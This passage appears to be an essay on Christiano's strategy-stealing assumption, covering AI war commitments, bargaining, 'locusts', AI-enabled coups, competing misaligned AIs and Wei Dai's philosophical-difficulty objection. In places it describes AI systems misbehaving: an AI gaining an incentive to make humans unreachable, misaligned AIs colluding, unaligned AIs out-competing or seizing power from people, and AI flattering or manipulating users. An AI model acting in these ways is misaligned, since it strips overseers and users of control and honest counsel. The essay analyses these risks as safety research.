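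One participant in the debate over Critch's stories described a war of this kind. Leaders see their AIs perform well at many tasks and wrongly assume they are also good at military strategy. The AIs commit to instant retaliation against certain moves, honestly believing this is safe, and convince the leaders that it is. Then something triggers the commitments, and the war moves too fast for anyone to intervene. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly hand over such decisions to an AI that couldn't forecast the danger. The reply was that the leaders might be able to take back control but be afraid to do so in the middle of a war.

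The usual response to concerns about negative-sum competition of any kind is that capable, aligned AIs would help their users coordinate. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, argued that people with aligned AIs could ask them to design more cooperative AIs. Even uncooperative AIs would have a reason to make themselves cooperative if there were a small chance that others would do the same.

Christiano suggests ways people could work together without agreeing on their ultimate goals. This matters if unaligned AIs with simple, explicit goals can merge easily. For example, 99 groups could pool their resources and hold a lottery for control of the total. Each would have a 1 in 99 chance of winning, so its expected share wouldn't change, and the winner could plan as a single agent. The groups could also agree to delay the draw, to give themselves time to become wiser and bargain over what to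 do with the universe. Less drastically, they could divide the proceeds of a joint project, or let members vote to block certain uses of them.

All these arrangements require promises the parties can trust. AIs may be good at making such promises, for instance by creating successors whose instructions others can inspect. An AI could then commit to cooperating if and only if the other side has made the same commitment.

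But commitments can also cause conflict. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies catastrophic failures of cooperation, describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. If it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in these incompatible demands before either finds out. More intelligence doesn't obviously solve this, because each AI gains by committing first. The center's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, which introduces work by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, adds that early competition may be so intense that adopting cooperative technology is risky. And even perfect promises and full disclosure can't by themselves prevent miscoordination or satisfy an agent that prefers conflict.

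The agenda proposes to reduce the harm of failed bargaining instead of making bargaining succeed. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents negotiate that leaves them all better off, whatever their original strategies were. They might agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Suppose a real war would destroy half the prize and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can then expect 25% of the original prize from a real war and 50% from a simulated one, even though neither has lowered its demands and they still disagree about what is fair.

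This approach has difficulties too. An agent that expects a simulated war instead of a real one might demand more than it otherwise would, so its opponent will want evidence that its demands haven't risen. The two might also insist on different versions of the agreement, and would then have to bargain over which to use. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports, though only from anecdotal experience, that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these agreements.

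Developers could even accidentally rule out agreements that require an AI to adopt an additional goal. A rule that an AI may never change its values without human approval is a sensible way to keep it corrigible, but it would block such an agreement if a war had killed everyone who could approve the change. The agenda suggests an exception for cases where the AI can't reach any humans. This exception would need careful design because it would also give the AI an incentive to make humans unreachable.

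Aligned AI therefore makes coordination more likely, but mainly when there is time to consult people and verify promises. An AI could be as good as any rival at gaining influence and still be bad at coordinating. The standard doesn't cover coordination, so designers would have to test for it separately.

### Threats that a majority can't copy

In an example from Christiano, 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another. The minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority would not benefit from copying this threat, because it would risk its 99% for a chance to gain one percentage point, while the minority risks its 1% for a chance to gain 49.

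If the majority gives in, it keeps 50%. If it refuses, and the minority carries out the threat with probability $p$, the majority can expect

$$0.99(1-p).$$

This is more than 0.5 as long as $p$ is below about 49%. By that measure, the majority should refuse all but the most credible threats. But few people would accept a 40% chance of extinction to get a better average outcome. Giving in is also dangerous, because another small group could make the same demand the next day.

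A possible defence is a surrogate goal, which the Center on Long-Term Risk also discusses. A designer gives an AI a new, harmless goal, such as preserving a worthless statue, and makes the AI care about it slightly more than its original goal. Anyone who wants to extort concessions from the AI then has reason to threaten the statue instead, and the users lose very little if the threat is carried out. This could work against an extortionist who only wants concessions, but not against somebody who wants to destroy the world anyway.

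Some agents might not mind if the world is destroyed, which would let them use productive but dangerous technologies that others avoid. Christiano doesn't think this is a major problem, because causing extinction on purpose is much easier than causing it by accident. Fewer people are trying to cause extinction than are willing to risk it, but he doubts the difference is large enough to make accidents the greater danger. He is therefore arguing only that recklessness is less dangerous than deliberate destruction, and he allows that future technology could change this.

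A comment under Carlsmith's talk gives the extreme case of vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which empty space collapses into a more stable state and destroys everything the collapse reaches. If agents with very few resources could cause it, a majority would need to police every place where anyone lived.

Scruples about how to acquire resources can also put people at a disadvantage. If people hold them strongly, Christiano thinks the strategy-stealing assumption probably fails unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. He expects the effect to be small, because most of what people want in the short term is compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources, but he isn't confident.

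### Locusts

A paperclip maker has reason not to waste resources it could turn into paperclips. Carlsmith contrasts it with "locusts", his name for agents that only want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. In his example, locusts arrive in a galaxy and burn nearly all of it to reach the next one 1% faster. Neither a human nor a paperclip maker would copy that plan, because it burns the resources they want to use.

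The locusts' opponents couldn't bargain with them either. Humans and paperclip makers could agree not to burn galaxies, since burning them would leave both worse off, but there is nothing locusts would rather do with a galaxy than burn it. If locusts started an arms race, their opponents couldn't negotiate an end to it.

Locusts can appear without anyone designing them. An agent that starts out wanting resources for some purpose may come to want them for their own sake, and if this makes it more competitive, its values will spread. Carlsmith thinks the same pressure could act within any group trying to keep locusts out.

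How bad this would be depends on the physics of space travel and war. If both sides can travel at close to the speed of light, burning extra fuel hardly helps. If defence is easier than attack, people can keep the galaxies they reach first. A commenter on the talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in most respects at perhaps 80%, and estimated that doing nothing about locusts might therefore lose about 20% of the value of the future. Carlsmith had already said he was surprised by how confidently people tell him that space war favours the defender.

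The 20% figure assumes that locusts take everything if attack has the advantage and nothing if it doesn't. They might take less than everything in the first case, but they could also take something in the second, because easy defence protects only places that somebody already holds and locusts could reach unclaimed galaxies first. This problem also appears in the comments, as a race to launch space probes that would penalise people who wanted to think before setting out. Even the optimistic estimate, a loss of a fifth of the future, is much larger than the 1% loss in Christiano's example.

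### Stopping a minority without copying it

Christiano pointed out that the majority can restrain a minority, which is the best reply to the threats, the reckless agents and the locusts. Restraint works best early, because locusts are much easier to stop when they own one laboratory than when they own a thousand galaxies.

Carlsmith agrees that the best futures would probably require restraining competition a good deal, at least against locusts, but he finds the idea frightening. People might have to ban certain kinds of minds and limit space settlement, population growth, new technology or weapons. He compares this to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. A government powerful enough to enforce such limits might become tyrannical, or might just be incompetent and prevent anyone from learning or trying new things. It would also have to keep its values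 from drifting for as long as competition remained possible.

A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested that people could allow all values except those of locusts, which would require much less control. Carlsmith thought this would help if locusts were the only serious problem, but that someone would first have to go through all the other ways strategy-stealing could fail.

Steven Byrnes is more pessimistic about the near future. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), he doubts that well-behaved AIs would reliably protect people from badly behaved ones. Effective defence might require drastic or illegal actions, and people may not trust their AIs enough to allow such actions. Defence also has to work every time. If defenders have a 99.9% chance of stopping each attempt to cause a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts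 succeeds is about 63%.

These doubts make it more important for aligned AI to be competitive, because a stronger rival will probably be better at hiding. Stopping one unaligned AI that owns 1% of the world may be easier than stopping thousands of small ones, because with thousands there are more attempts to stop and only one has to succeed.

### Users who want to seize power

In the winner-take-all version of the 99-to-1 case, humans have a 99% chance of winning, but a human win would go to just one of 99 groups, and the other 98 would end up with nothing. This counts as a success under the strategy-stealing assumption, and an AI that could match any strategy for any user would help people bring it about.

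Anyone who seizes power today needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, argues that AI could replace them. The report warns of AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the most capable AI. Friederich's *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies* (2023) argues more broadly that AI that always tries to do what its operators want would create catastrophic risks of its own, mainly because of the power involved. He proposes that democracies aim for symbiosis with AI instead of intent alignment.

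An AI could instead serve its users in most things but refuse to help them take over. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, instructs Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. The aim is for AIs to refuse, as soldiers and officials sometimes have, so that a would-be dictator still can't find enough accomplices. Claude may decline openly, but it isn't supposed to deceive its overseers or sabotage their attempts to correct it.

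Read literally, the strategy-stealing standard forbids an AI from refusing to help its users with a coup. If an unaligned AI can gain influence through a coup and the users' AI won't help with one, the users may gain less. Christiano says that an AI should avoid what its user would consider serious harm, but this doesn't stop the AI from helping a user who thinks a coup is a good idea.

How much the users lose depends on how likely a coup is to succeed. Suppose that a group holds a share $r$ of the world's resources, that a successful coup would give it everything, and that a failed one would leave it with nothing. If the coup succeeds with probability $s$, the group can expect a share of $s$, compared with the $r$ it can expect to keep by competing lawfully. The coup therefore raises its expected share only if $s > r$. A group with 1% of the resources gives up nothing on average by using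 an AI that refuses to help with a coup, as long as other people can keep the chance of success below 1%. If the chance is 10%, an unaligned AI with the same resources can expect ten times as much as the group. So an AI that refuses can stay competitive if coups are unlikely enough to succeed, and widespread refusal would help to make them so.

There is also a case for applying the standard to all human groups together. When one group of people overthrows another, humanity's total influence stays the same, so AIs that refuse to help with such coups don't reduce the 99%. People would lose part of the total only if an unaligned AI seized power and their own AIs were unable to resist it. An AI could therefore refuse to carry out coups and still meet this form of the standard, but it would have to help people defend themselves against coups.

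But an AI that can refuse must be able to tell when it should. During a disputed election, both sides may claim to be defending the constitution. An AI that misjudged the situation might abandon the legitimate government, and if most people used copies of it, they could all lose their AI's help at once. Anyone who can retrain the model can also train it not to refuse, which is why Davidson and colleagues worry about secret loyalties as well as open ones.

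### Competing AIs with different faults

The argument so far requires each user to have her own aligned AI. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a user may be able to do nearly as well with several AIs that are misaligned in different ways.

In one example, a doctor consults AIs that drug companies have built or sponsored. Suppose there are three companies, and each AI values the benefit to the patient, $u$, plus an extra amount $b$ if the doctor prescribes its own company's drug. Whichever of the three drugs she chooses, the average of the AIs' goals is $u + b/3$. The $b/3$ is the same for every drug, so it doesn't affect which one is best. The doctor's goal is therefore equivalent to the average of the three AIs' goals, even though no single AI shares it.

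The general condition is that some weighted mixture of the AIs' goals comes close to the user's:

$$\left|\sum_{i} w_i U_i(a,y)+c-u(a,y)\right|\le\varepsilon$$

for every action $a$ and every state of the world $y$. Here $U_i$ is the goal of AI number $i$, the weights $w_i$ are never negative and add up to at most 1, and $c$ is a constant. The error $\varepsilon$ should be small. This is easier to satisfy when there are many AIs with different biases.

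Each provider first commits to a rule for how its AI will converse, much as a company does when it releases a fixed version of a model. The user knows the rules, talks to the AIs and then decides what to do. Collina and colleagues study Nash equilibria, in which no provider could do better by changing only its own rule. They prove three results:

- If a perfectly aligned AI could teach the user which action is best, she also learns it in every equilibrium with the misaligned ones.
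- She does nearly as well if she honestly reports how good each action seems to her, then chooses at random in a way that strongly favours the better ones. This requires that a perfectly aligned AI could have taught her roughly how good every action was.
- If she evaluates each AI and then uses only the best one, she does about as well as with an aligned AI, without any further assumption about who knows what.

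They also tested whether a good mixture is likely to exist. In one experiment, a language model with a handwritten prompt played a human judging 1,000 ethical scenarios. Up to 100 paraphrases of the prompt produced imperfect copies, which stood in for misaligned AIs. The best mixture of these copies matched the "human" substantially better than any single copy did. The results were similar for film ratings and for real people's answers to opinion surveys. In a separate simulation of providers competing to be chosen, the user always did at least as well as the theory predicted.

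But mixing removes only the faults that differ between AIs. If the doctor can also prescribe nothing, all three AIs favour drugs over leaving the patient alone, and any mixture that gives their goals some weight keeps this bias. AIs trained in similar ways may share a fault like that, such as preferring whatever looks good to the people scoring them. The paraphrased prompts all aimed at the same judgements, so they were unlikely to show a shared fault.

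The user in the model also makes every decision herself, so the results don't cover AIs that act for her faster than she can follow. The result about choosing the best AI requires her to know how well each one serves her, which would take ten years in the case of the obscure metal. The AIs might also collude, since an equilibrium rules out only gains that a provider could make by acting alone.

### What the objections count against

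Wars, threats and locusts are all reasons to doubt that meeting the standard is enough for a good collective outcome. Users can have AI as good as any rival's and still destroy much of what they were competing for, or lose it to an agent whose plan they can't use. Someone with equally good AI can also lose her only resource when AI replaces her at work. But none of these cases is a reason to accept weaker AI while others keep stronger AI.

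The production web counts against the hope that people will insist on AI that meets the standard once someone has built such AI. It doesn't count against the standard's sufficiency in the same way, because the boards' AIs fail the standard.

The power-seizure objection shows that meeting the standard isn't sufficient for an acceptable future, because AI that meets it could help one group take everything. Meeting it for every user and every strategy isn't necessary either, since an AI that refuses to help with a coup may be worth having even if it fails the literal test. The objection doesn't undermine the weaker requirement that people together can hold their share of influence against unaligned AI.

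Collina and colleagues weaken the requirement in another way. If their assumptions hold, a user can do well even if none of her AIs would pass the test alone, so a designer should apply the test to the whole set of AIs she can use.

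## Whether humans would use the influence wisely

Keeping influence flexible helps people only if they eventually make good decisions with it. In the earlier comparison between obedient AI and AI with built-in values, obedient AI was worth $0.99q$, where $q$ is the probability that people who keep their influence eventually use it well. If $q$ is 0.3, raising the human share from 90% to 99% adds less than 0.03 to the value of the future, while raising $q$ to 0.4 adds about 0.1. Wei Dai has argued for years that $q$ may be low and that AI could make it lower.

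### The argument from philosophical difficulty

Wei Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, claims that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. As an objection to the strategy-stealing standard, his argument goes roughly like this:

1. How well the long-run future goes depends on philosophical questions that nobody has settled, such as which beings matter morally.
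2. An AI that meets the standard leaves those questions to its users.
3. People are slow and unreliable at answering them, and AI will speed up technology and persuasion more than it speeds up philosophy.
4. Before people find the answers, someone may corrupt their values, or they may give their influence away or miss a decision that couldn't wait.
5. Therefore people could keep their full share of influence and still get a bad future.

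Step 2 is true by definition, because the standard contains no theory of what is good.

A reader called William_S questioned step 1, asking whether people need complete answers or only answers good enough for a pretty good future, such as one in which our descendants live happy lives. Wei Dai replied that there is a significant chance of getting lucky in this way, but that people trying to avoid catastrophe shouldn't rely on it.

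How much luck people need depends on what the unanswered questions are about. Suppose a civilisation runs trillions of simple learning programs to manage its industry. Its citizens can ignore whether the programs matter and still live well if the programs feel nothing, but any suffering in the programs could outweigh everything good in the citizens' lives. One such question is enough to make step 1 plausible, though nobody knows how many there are.

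### Philosophy as a way of handling the unfamiliar

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Wei Dai describes philosophy as what people do when they face a question they have no established method for answering. This often happens when circumstances change. A machine-learning system given data unlike its training data tends to extrapolate more or less at random, but people sometimes notice that a case is unfamiliar and feel confused, which stops them from confidently applying old habits. For example, someone who learned her morals from dealing with people and pets may hesitate when asked whether a learning algorithm deserves protection.

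One commenter thought ordinary probability theory could account for this. If a coin lands heads 1,000 times and then tails, a good reasoner becomes less sure about the coin and starts to explore. That may explain how people notice they are confused, but not how they find new concepts, which is what matters when nobody knows the possible answers.

Wei Dai suspects that philosophy can solve any kind of problem, but only very slowly, so people have benefited most from using it to find faster methods. Philosophers who worked out how to do science or logic let others answer particular questions without doing philosophy each time. Metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how to tell whether it is going well, would do the same for philosophy itself. Wei Dai wants to understand philosophy at least as well as people now understand mathematics.

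People can't currently tell when they have finished answering a philosophical question, whereas in mathematics a proof settles the dispute. Wei Dai compares philosophy to a theoretical computer described by Jürgen Schmidhuber, which can keep revising its output and counts as solving a problem if it eventually settles on the right answer. Anyone watching the machine knows its current answer but not whether it will change. People who planned to finish philosophy before deciding what to do with the universe would likewise not know when they had finished.

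### Why it is hard to train an AI to do this

Wei Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing new ideas and arguments, evaluating existing ones, and using what is learned to change how both are done. A philosopher might propose that insects matter morally because they avoid injury, decide that the argument is too weak, and then revise their view of which arguments about insects are worth making.

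Developers could probably train a network to imitate people's evaluations, then have it search for the arguments that score best. But they have few examples of original ideas to train on, and nobody can observe the internal changes that make someone a better philosopher. The search would also favour arguments that exploit flaws in the evaluator, as happens in approval-based training. Wei Dai allows that this shortcut might turn out well, but sees no way to be confident about it without understanding philosophy better.

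A commenter proposed building a series of progressively better models and checking whether they come to agree with each other and with people reasoning in a protected environment. Wei Dai answered that the models might all fail on whole classes of problems that nobody had thought to test. Models trained in similar ways could also share the same blind spot, which would make their agreement weak evidence.

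These difficulties show that philosophy is hard to automate, but step 3 depends on whether AI makes philosophy fall behind technology faster than it would have anyway. Rohin Shah, who discussed the argument with Wei Dai at length, pointed out that philosophy already lags behind technology.

Wei Dai gave two reasons to expect AI to improve faster at technical work than at philosophy. Engineers can check an AI's work against experiments and simulations, so they can push it hard without it going badly wrong, while philosophers have no comparable check. Developers will also put more effort into technical ability if customers pay more for it. Shah countered that a lot of philosophical writing is easily available online, and that humans are barely capable of philosophy, which may leave AI more room to improve on them. He also expected AI to have roughly the same mix of abilities as people. He described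 some of these intuitions as extremely fragile and probably wrong.

Wei Dai conceded that AI might turn out to be good at philosophy, since humans became able to do it for reasons nobody understands. But people would be relying on a process they couldn't explain, and they wouldn't know whether the AI was helping or misleading them. Shah agreed that this was a strong argument.

AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* makes the optimistic case that AI at or above human level would be wise and philosophical. It defines wisdom as skill at predicting the real-world results of planning and reasoning by particular rules of thumb. Developers may well be able to train AI for this skill, since its predictions can eventually be checked against what happens. But an AI could excel at such predictions and still not know which results are worth wanting.

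There is little direct evidence. In an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all of the engineering for a research paper but seemed unable to judge what good research was, which fits Wei Dai's expectation. But the experiment involved only two papers, and neither tested moral reasoning. Step 3 is plausible as a forecast of what happens if nobody makes a special effort, but the argument doesn't show that AI can't learn philosophy.

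### Values outside the conditions that formed them

Even a well-meaning AI might damage its user's values. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), Wei Dai notes that machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data and on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool them. He sees no reason to think human values are free of similar weaknesses.

Suppose a grieving woman asks her AI for relief and it finds a safe way for her to switch grief off. Her sense of when grief is appropriate comes from a world where nobody could do that. She might use the method once and be glad, or she might gradually stop caring whether the people around her live or die, even though the AI did what she wanted at every step.

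Shah expected overseers who care about philosophy to think of this danger and tell their AIs to be careful. Wei Dai objected that competition may force companies to sell AI that does what its users want, so the users would have to be careful too. Wei Dai added that a cautious AI would have to ask its user about many unfamiliar choices, and that the questions might change what the user values. Shah replied that such a question would presumably also corrupt someone who thought of it without AI, and that the AI could hold back risky questions until people had a theory of how values become corrupted. This rule is sensible when the AI can recognise a risky question. But AI would raise far more of these questions each year than people would have thought of alone, and users who face competition may not be able to wait for the theory.

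Values can change without being corrupted. Christiano imagines a 16th-century nobleman. Later generations will probably disappoint him if he has very specific wishes for the future. But if he thinks they will be wiser and should get what they want, he only has to make sure that nobody does anything rash in the meantime. Christiano leans towards the second attitude, partly because his own values would not exist if earlier generations had not given way. He is less comfortable with unprecedented changes, such as those that might follow from genetic engineering. A defender of the standard therefore needs some way to tell growth from corruption, which is itself a philosophical problem.

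### Persuasion

Other people may also set out to change what a user wants. If an AI does whatever its user wants, a rival who can change the user's mind doesn't need to defeat the AI. Christiano thinks people could protect themselves by avoiding conversation outside tightly controlled settings, but he doubts they would accept this, because cutting off contact with other humans is a much greater sacrifice than what physical safety requires.

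Christiano worries more about asymmetric persuasion, in which some values are easier to spread than others. His example is an ideology whose only aim is to maximise the complexity of the universe. If it wins converts more easily than subtler values do, its followers have a strategy that nobody else can copy. He welcomes some kinds of argument and would accept some of the changes of mind they produce. But if a computer searched by brute force for an argument that made somebody adopt this ideology, he wouldn't conclude that the result was probably fine.

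AI is already very good at persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared conversational AI with skilled people who had strong incentives to succeed. The AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

The donations are especially useful evidence because people who give money away have done more than change a survey answer. But donating is a much smaller step than changing what you want for the distant future. A contest between AI and humans also doesn't show whether AI makes simple ideologies spread faster than subtle ones. Researchers could test this by giving the same AI to advocates of both and comparing how many converts each had a year later.

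If AI helped every cause equally, the strategy-stealing assumption would still hold, since each side could match the other's persuaders, but people's judgement could get worse. For example, if two movements with equally good AI compete for the same voters, neither has an advantage in influence, but the voters' opinions may now depend mostly on which AI spoke to them last. Both movements' AIs could therefore meet the standard while $q$ falls.

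Shah saw deliberate manipulation mainly as a problem of incentives, which policy might address. Wei Dai wanted technical work as well, such as an AI that understands philosophical reasoning well enough to distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones and warn its user. He also suggested a hybrid design in which an AI would consult idealised humans and could later undo damage to its user's values, possibly by persuading her to return to her earlier ones. But an AI may be unable to tell a user who has sincerely changed her mind from one who has been tricked. If it reversed every large change in her values, it would take away the control that the standard is meant to protect.

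### Giving the influence away

People might also hand their influence to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea, even if no one had manipulated or beaten them. Christiano raised this danger and contrasted it with simply dropping out of the competition.

In the earlier example, 99 human groups compete with one unaligned AI. If 20 of the groups stop caring about the distant future and spend everything they have, 80 competitors remain, and the unaligned AI's expected share rises from 1% to 1.25%. If the 20 groups instead give their resources to AIs whose goals they wouldn't endorse after more thought, all 100 competitors remain, and the unaligned AIs' combined expected share is 21%.

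People might give their resources to an AI because they believe, perhaps correctly, that it is wise or a worthy successor to humanity. Christiano finds it fairly clear that he should care about what the next human generation wants, but much less clear when he should extend the same sympathy to AI. A group that decides too quickly to give its resources to an AI can't take them back.

An AI that meets the standard would presumably advise its user against making an irreversible gift if it thought she would regret it, but she could still overrule the AI. If it refused to let her, it would be obeying her only when it agreed, which is the problem discussed earlier.

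### Decisions that may not wait

When Wei Dai worries that some decisions may come too late, he measures lateness in computation rather than clock time. A bargaining example shows how thinking for longer could hurt.

Suppose our civilisation and another can never communicate, but each can work out much about how the other reasons. Each could use some of its resources in ways the other values, and they have to divide the gains from this trade. If their demands add up to more than 100%, neither gets anything. Once we work out that the other civilisation will demand 60%, our best reply is to demand 40%. The other civilisation can predict that reply, so it has a reason to demand 60%. If we had committed to demanding 50% before working out anything, a demand for 60% would have gained it nothing.

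Our position got worse because of what we learned, however long we took to learn it. Finnveden therefore thinks that only learning relevant to the bargain matters.

If the race on Earth did teach an AI something relevant, Finnveden would leave these decisions to an AI that had learned nothing from it. The competing AI would refuse to bargain with other worlds in the meantime. He also said it was far from obvious that learning such lessons early would be bad.

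His remedy requires people to commit now to using the naive AI, and to keep that commitment after living through the competition. By then they might know enough to think the naive AI was about to make a foolish bargain, and they would be tempted to step in. The whole subject is speculative, since nobody knows whether such civilisations exist or whether anyone can bargain with them.

More ordinary moral decisions could also come up during the race. Wei Dai suggested that the best way for an unaligned AI to gain resources might be to run enormous numbers of programs that suffer, and that it might even choose this method so that people with scruples couldn't copy it. Christiano wasn't sure an AI could deliberately set things up this way. Either way, the user's AI has to decide whether to use the same method. Christiano wants the AI to avoid what its user would consider serious harm, but she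 may have no idea whether a program can suffer. If she forbids the method and the programs feel nothing, she falls behind for no reason, but if she allows it and they do suffer, she can't make up for it by reaching the right conclusion 1,000 years later.

### Why deciding later may still be best

People who keep their influence can change how they make decisions as well as what they decide. If they find that they reason better in small groups, or with an AI that argues against them, they can switch to that method, which they couldn't do if they had already built their present values into a powerful AI.

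Christiano has a similar reason for treating idealised reflection as the best available stand-in for what a person really wants. He argues that any better idea "can just be absorbed into that process of reflection."

The weak point is that people have to recognise the better method when they see it. A society that has fallen for a simple ideology will tend to adopt methods that confirm it. Even without manipulation, the result may depend on accidents. A commenter on Wei Dai's 2026 post *The Long (Self-)Correction* pointed out that someone who tries to solve ethics by learning more has to learn things in some order, and what she reads first affects how she sees the rest. A perfect memory and enormous intelligence wouldn't obviously prevent this.

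The same commenter describes a student who thinks she values being a doctor because her parents would be proud. She trains for more than ten years and hates the job within a month. She can at least resign, whereas someone who fills the universe with whatever seemed most valuable at the time cannot reverse that decision.

Another participant replied that if his reflection went in a way he endorsed, he would call the result his true values. On this view, there is no separate correct answer that he could miss, which makes deciding well considerably easier. He could still fail by reflecting in a way he wouldn't endorse, for instance if someone manipulated him.

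The alternative, building good values into AI today, would require designers to answer the same questions in less time, with no chance to correct their errors afterwards. Most reasons to doubt that future people will do philosophy well apply equally to today's designers. The exceptions are the dangers that come with waiting, such as corruption, gifts that people can't take back and bargains that people lose because they have learned too much. Someone who thinks those dangers are large enough could reasonably prefer to lock in some values now. Otherwise, the difficulty of philosophy favours keeping options open.

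### Correcting the people first

Wei Dai once preferred an AI that understood its user's real goals to one that deferred to the user. By July 2026, he no longer thought either would be enough (*The Long (Self-)Correction*, 2026). He considers it a human flaw that people expect AI to be safe once it is aligned with humans or with some favourite moral theory.

He lists many human flaws. People lack a workable moral framework, are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and don't realise how bad they are. They care a lot about status but rarely mention it when discussing how to improve the future. Flattery and plausible arguments easily mislead them. He therefore thinks humans aren't ready to build extremely powerful AI and need a long period of correcting themselves first. More time to think might not be enough, because people would still have the same flaws.

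He is hopeful because humans have somehow made progress on these problems over a very long time. They may be able to continue if they preserve the conditions that allowed that progress and nobody gets the power to end it permanently.

The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the comments. He had proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity works out what it should do before taking radical and irreversible steps. Ord saw the two ideas as parts of the same thing, though he wasn't sure how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement. Ideally, he would allow thousands of years for the reflection, and he has calculated that it could take up to millions of years before humanity lost an appreciable fraction of what it could achieve.

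Ord would secure humanity against its present dangers first and then reflect, but Wei Dai doubts that people can be secure until they have mostly corrected themselves, because they might reach a wrong answer or stop reflecting too early out of overconfidence.

Even a small yearly risk adds up over a long process. If the chance of humanity's values becoming permanently corrupted were the same every year, it would have to be about 1 in 10,000 or lower for humanity to have a 90% chance of avoiding this for 1,000 years. Ord expects traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. If so, the yearly risk might fall as people learn, which means it could start somewhat above 1 in 10,000.

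One critic in the comments thought that the main obstacle, which Wei Dai mentioned only in parentheses, is that humans are bad at coordinating on a large scale. Nobody can begin a long correction while rivals are still racing to build superintelligence. This is a serious practical problem for the proposal, because companies and governments are far from agreeing even to slow down. In the meantime, people who have to compete still need AI that meets the standard, whatever their own flaws.

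### Asking more of the AI

One response is to raise the standard, so that an adequate AI must improve its user's reasoning as well as preserve her influence. Shah thought that an obedient AI would help with philosophy if people asked it to. Wei Dai doubted that it could help much if people had made little progress on metaphilosophy by the time they built it. Shah replied that if the problem is too hard for AI, it will be too hard whether or not people work on it now, and if it isn't, people can tell the AI later that they care about it. Wei Dai's best answer is that a head start matters, because an AI might not be able to reverse corruption that happens before it learns to recognise it.

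*AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* (2024) considers how developers might make AI wiser by technical means. They could try to prepare it for philosophically complex, high-stakes questions in general, or work on particular topics, such as how to handle harmful information. The general approach would be worth more if it succeeded, but it looks less tractable.

Helping people reason needn't make an AI uncompetitive if it takes little computing. In the earlier growth model, suppose that people's resources would grow by 5% a year, and that this help uses up 1% of that growth. Their resources then grow 0.05 percentage points a year more slowly than their rival's, and their share falls from 99% to about 98% over 1,000 years. If the help uses up 10% of their growth, their share falls to about 40%. An AI that delayed every investment so that people could deliberate would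 therefore fall too far behind.

Getting people to choose such an AI may be harder than paying for it. Many users would rather hear that they are right, so a company whose AI keeps challenging them could lose customers to a company whose AI flatters them. The flattered customers wouldn't necessarily lose any money or power. Shah hoped that most power would lie with careful overseers instead of end users, and that governments would limit how much harm users could do to others. But Wei Dai had already warned that so much power would itself corrupt the overseers, and Shah agreed that this was a problem.

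Companies also have little reason to fix faults that nobody notices. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Wei Dai, introduces his idea of "illegible problems", which are crucially important but which almost nobody is aware of. Bad philosophical advice could easily be one of them, because an investor may never find out that her AI talked her into a bad moral theory, though she would soon notice if it lost her money.

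For the same reason, it would be hard to test whether an AI met the higher standard. An AI rewarded for making people feel wiser could learn to do that without making them wiser. Developers could plant errors in arguments and measure whether people found more of them with the AI's help. This would test whether the AI helped people catch familiar kinds of bad reasoning, but not whether it could help with a question nobody knows how to answer.

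A more modest requirement would be easier to check. An AI could be required to give the best argument against its own advice, to avoid searching for whatever wording would most persuade its user, and to warn her before she does something she can't undo. These rules don't need a theory of metaphilosophy, and they would slow down only a few large decisions. The woman who wants to give her fortune to an admirable AI would have a reason to wait, though the rules wouldn't settle whether the AI deserved it.
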